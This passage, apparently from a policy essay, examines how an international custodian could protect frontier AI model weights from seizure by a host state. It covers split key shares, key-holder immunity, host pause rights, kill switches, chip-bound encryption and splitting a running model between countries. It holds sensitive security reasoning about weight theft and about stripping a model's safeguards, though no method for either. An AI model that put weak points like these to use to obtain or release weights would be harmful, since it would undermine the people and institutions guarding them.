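The remaining holders must delete their old shares, because two old shares would still reveal the secret. The custodian also has to replace the lost holder. With one of nine shares disabled, six people can still open the weights, but three can now block access instead of four. Six holders can create a share for a deputy without rebuilding the key. If the host detained four people at once, the other five could not do this, so the custodian would need spare shares in another country.

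Ideally, a share would be disabled automatically when its holder misses a daily check-in, so that nobody has to decide what to do after receiving a court order. The custodian should also record the date when this happens. Under the UK's 2000 law, a court presumes that someone who once had a key still has it unless there is evidence to the contrary, so a key-holder whose card had wiped itself might need that record to avoid a conviction.

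### The host's objections

A government might first object that the clauses would protect a dishonest key-holder from the police if she sold her share, helped a criminal copy the weights, or committed a serious crime at home. Part of this objection is easy to answer, since theft is not an official act, the custodian has a duty to cooperate with the police, and one share alone cannot decrypt anything.

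But the custodian would be judging its own employee, as the United Nations did when Israel accused UNRWA staff of joining the October 2023 attack. The host should be able to demand that the custodian suspend a suspect's access at once, and that an outside investigator examine the evidence. The agreement could limit the host to suspending one person at a time and require the custodian to activate a deputy's share the same day, to keep the host from using this power to block a release.

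The possibility of a dangerous release is a stronger objection. Someone who obtains a model's weights could strip out its safeguards and spread the altered copy, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. Nobody can recall the weights once copies have spread. If the other members outvoted the host and chose to release a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the host would be right to want some protection beyond its vote.

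For that reason the custodian should accept some delay. The host could have the right to pause each release once, for up to two weeks, if it gave the arbitrators evidence of a specific danger. A mistaken two-week pause would be less serious than a mistaken release, which could be permanent. In return, the host would have to leave the key-holders alone. It would then have a lawful way to raise a real concern, so if it arrested someone instead, the other members would have good reason to suspect its motives.

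Finally, the host could object on general national security grounds, because it would have to protect a building that its own police could not search and that might attract foreign spies or even an attack. The custodian could reply that encrypted weights are of little use to a thief without the keys, and that the host could ask the custodian to leave. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg allows either side to withdraw with 24 months' notice. After the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's representative.

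Two years is too long for a government that fears a war. A custodian could offer to stop all decryption on the host's territory as soon as the host declared an emergency, and to move the encrypted files out within 30 days. This would satisfy a host that wanted the weights gone, but a host that wanted to keep them would have no reason to accept it. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably ignore any agreement.

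### Weights that are already running

To run a model, a data centre has to decrypt the weights and load them into its chips' memory. From then on, nobody needs the key. If the host sent soldiers into the building, they could copy the weights from the machines or keep using the model without violating the key-holder's immunity.

The seizure would still be unlawful if the machines were inviolable. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that dedicated servers in a rented part of a data centre could count as an organization's premises. Space on servers shared with other customers could not, although the organization's data would still count as its archives. These rules would help the custodian complain afterwards, but they would not physically keep the host from the weights as encryption had done.

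The host might not need soldiers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of facilities essential to national defence and make companies accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government might use this law to centralize AI development, but notes that whether this is feasible is contested. If a custodian rented its machines from an American company, such an order would go to that company and would not involve the key-holders.

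Forethought proposes kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of every founding member could use if the United States tried to take over. A switch that cut the power would clear the weights from the chips' working memory, but it would have to work before anyone copied them. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept such switches. He suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. But the American chips would then keep running, and if they held a full copy of the weights, the other founders could not stop the United States from using it.

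Another approach is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. A host that copied the file could not run it elsewhere. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an attacker with physical access might extract the private key from a chip, unless the manufacturer had substantially hardened the chip. A host that had seized the building would have physical access for as long as it needed.

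The same work describes a way to split a running model's weights between two sites. If the sites were in different countries, neither government could seize the whole model from its own territory. Producing each answer would require sending data between the sites, which would slow the model down. If the part held abroad was small, the host might also be able to train a substitute for it.

For weights in use, location may therefore matter more than any personal immunity. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) advise a partnership of mid-sized AI powers to minimize its use of computing power that is foreign-owned or located in non-member states. They hope that better hardware security will make it harder for data centre owners to exploit their physical access, but this may take some time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)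 cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and a host state would also have the advantage of controlling the surrounding territory.

Some plans would put the weights within each government's reach from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a joint project could transfer a finished model to licensed companies or public agencies in every participating country, which would adapt it and sell access. Each government would have a working copy on its own territory and could pressure the local licence-holder without having to find a key-holder.
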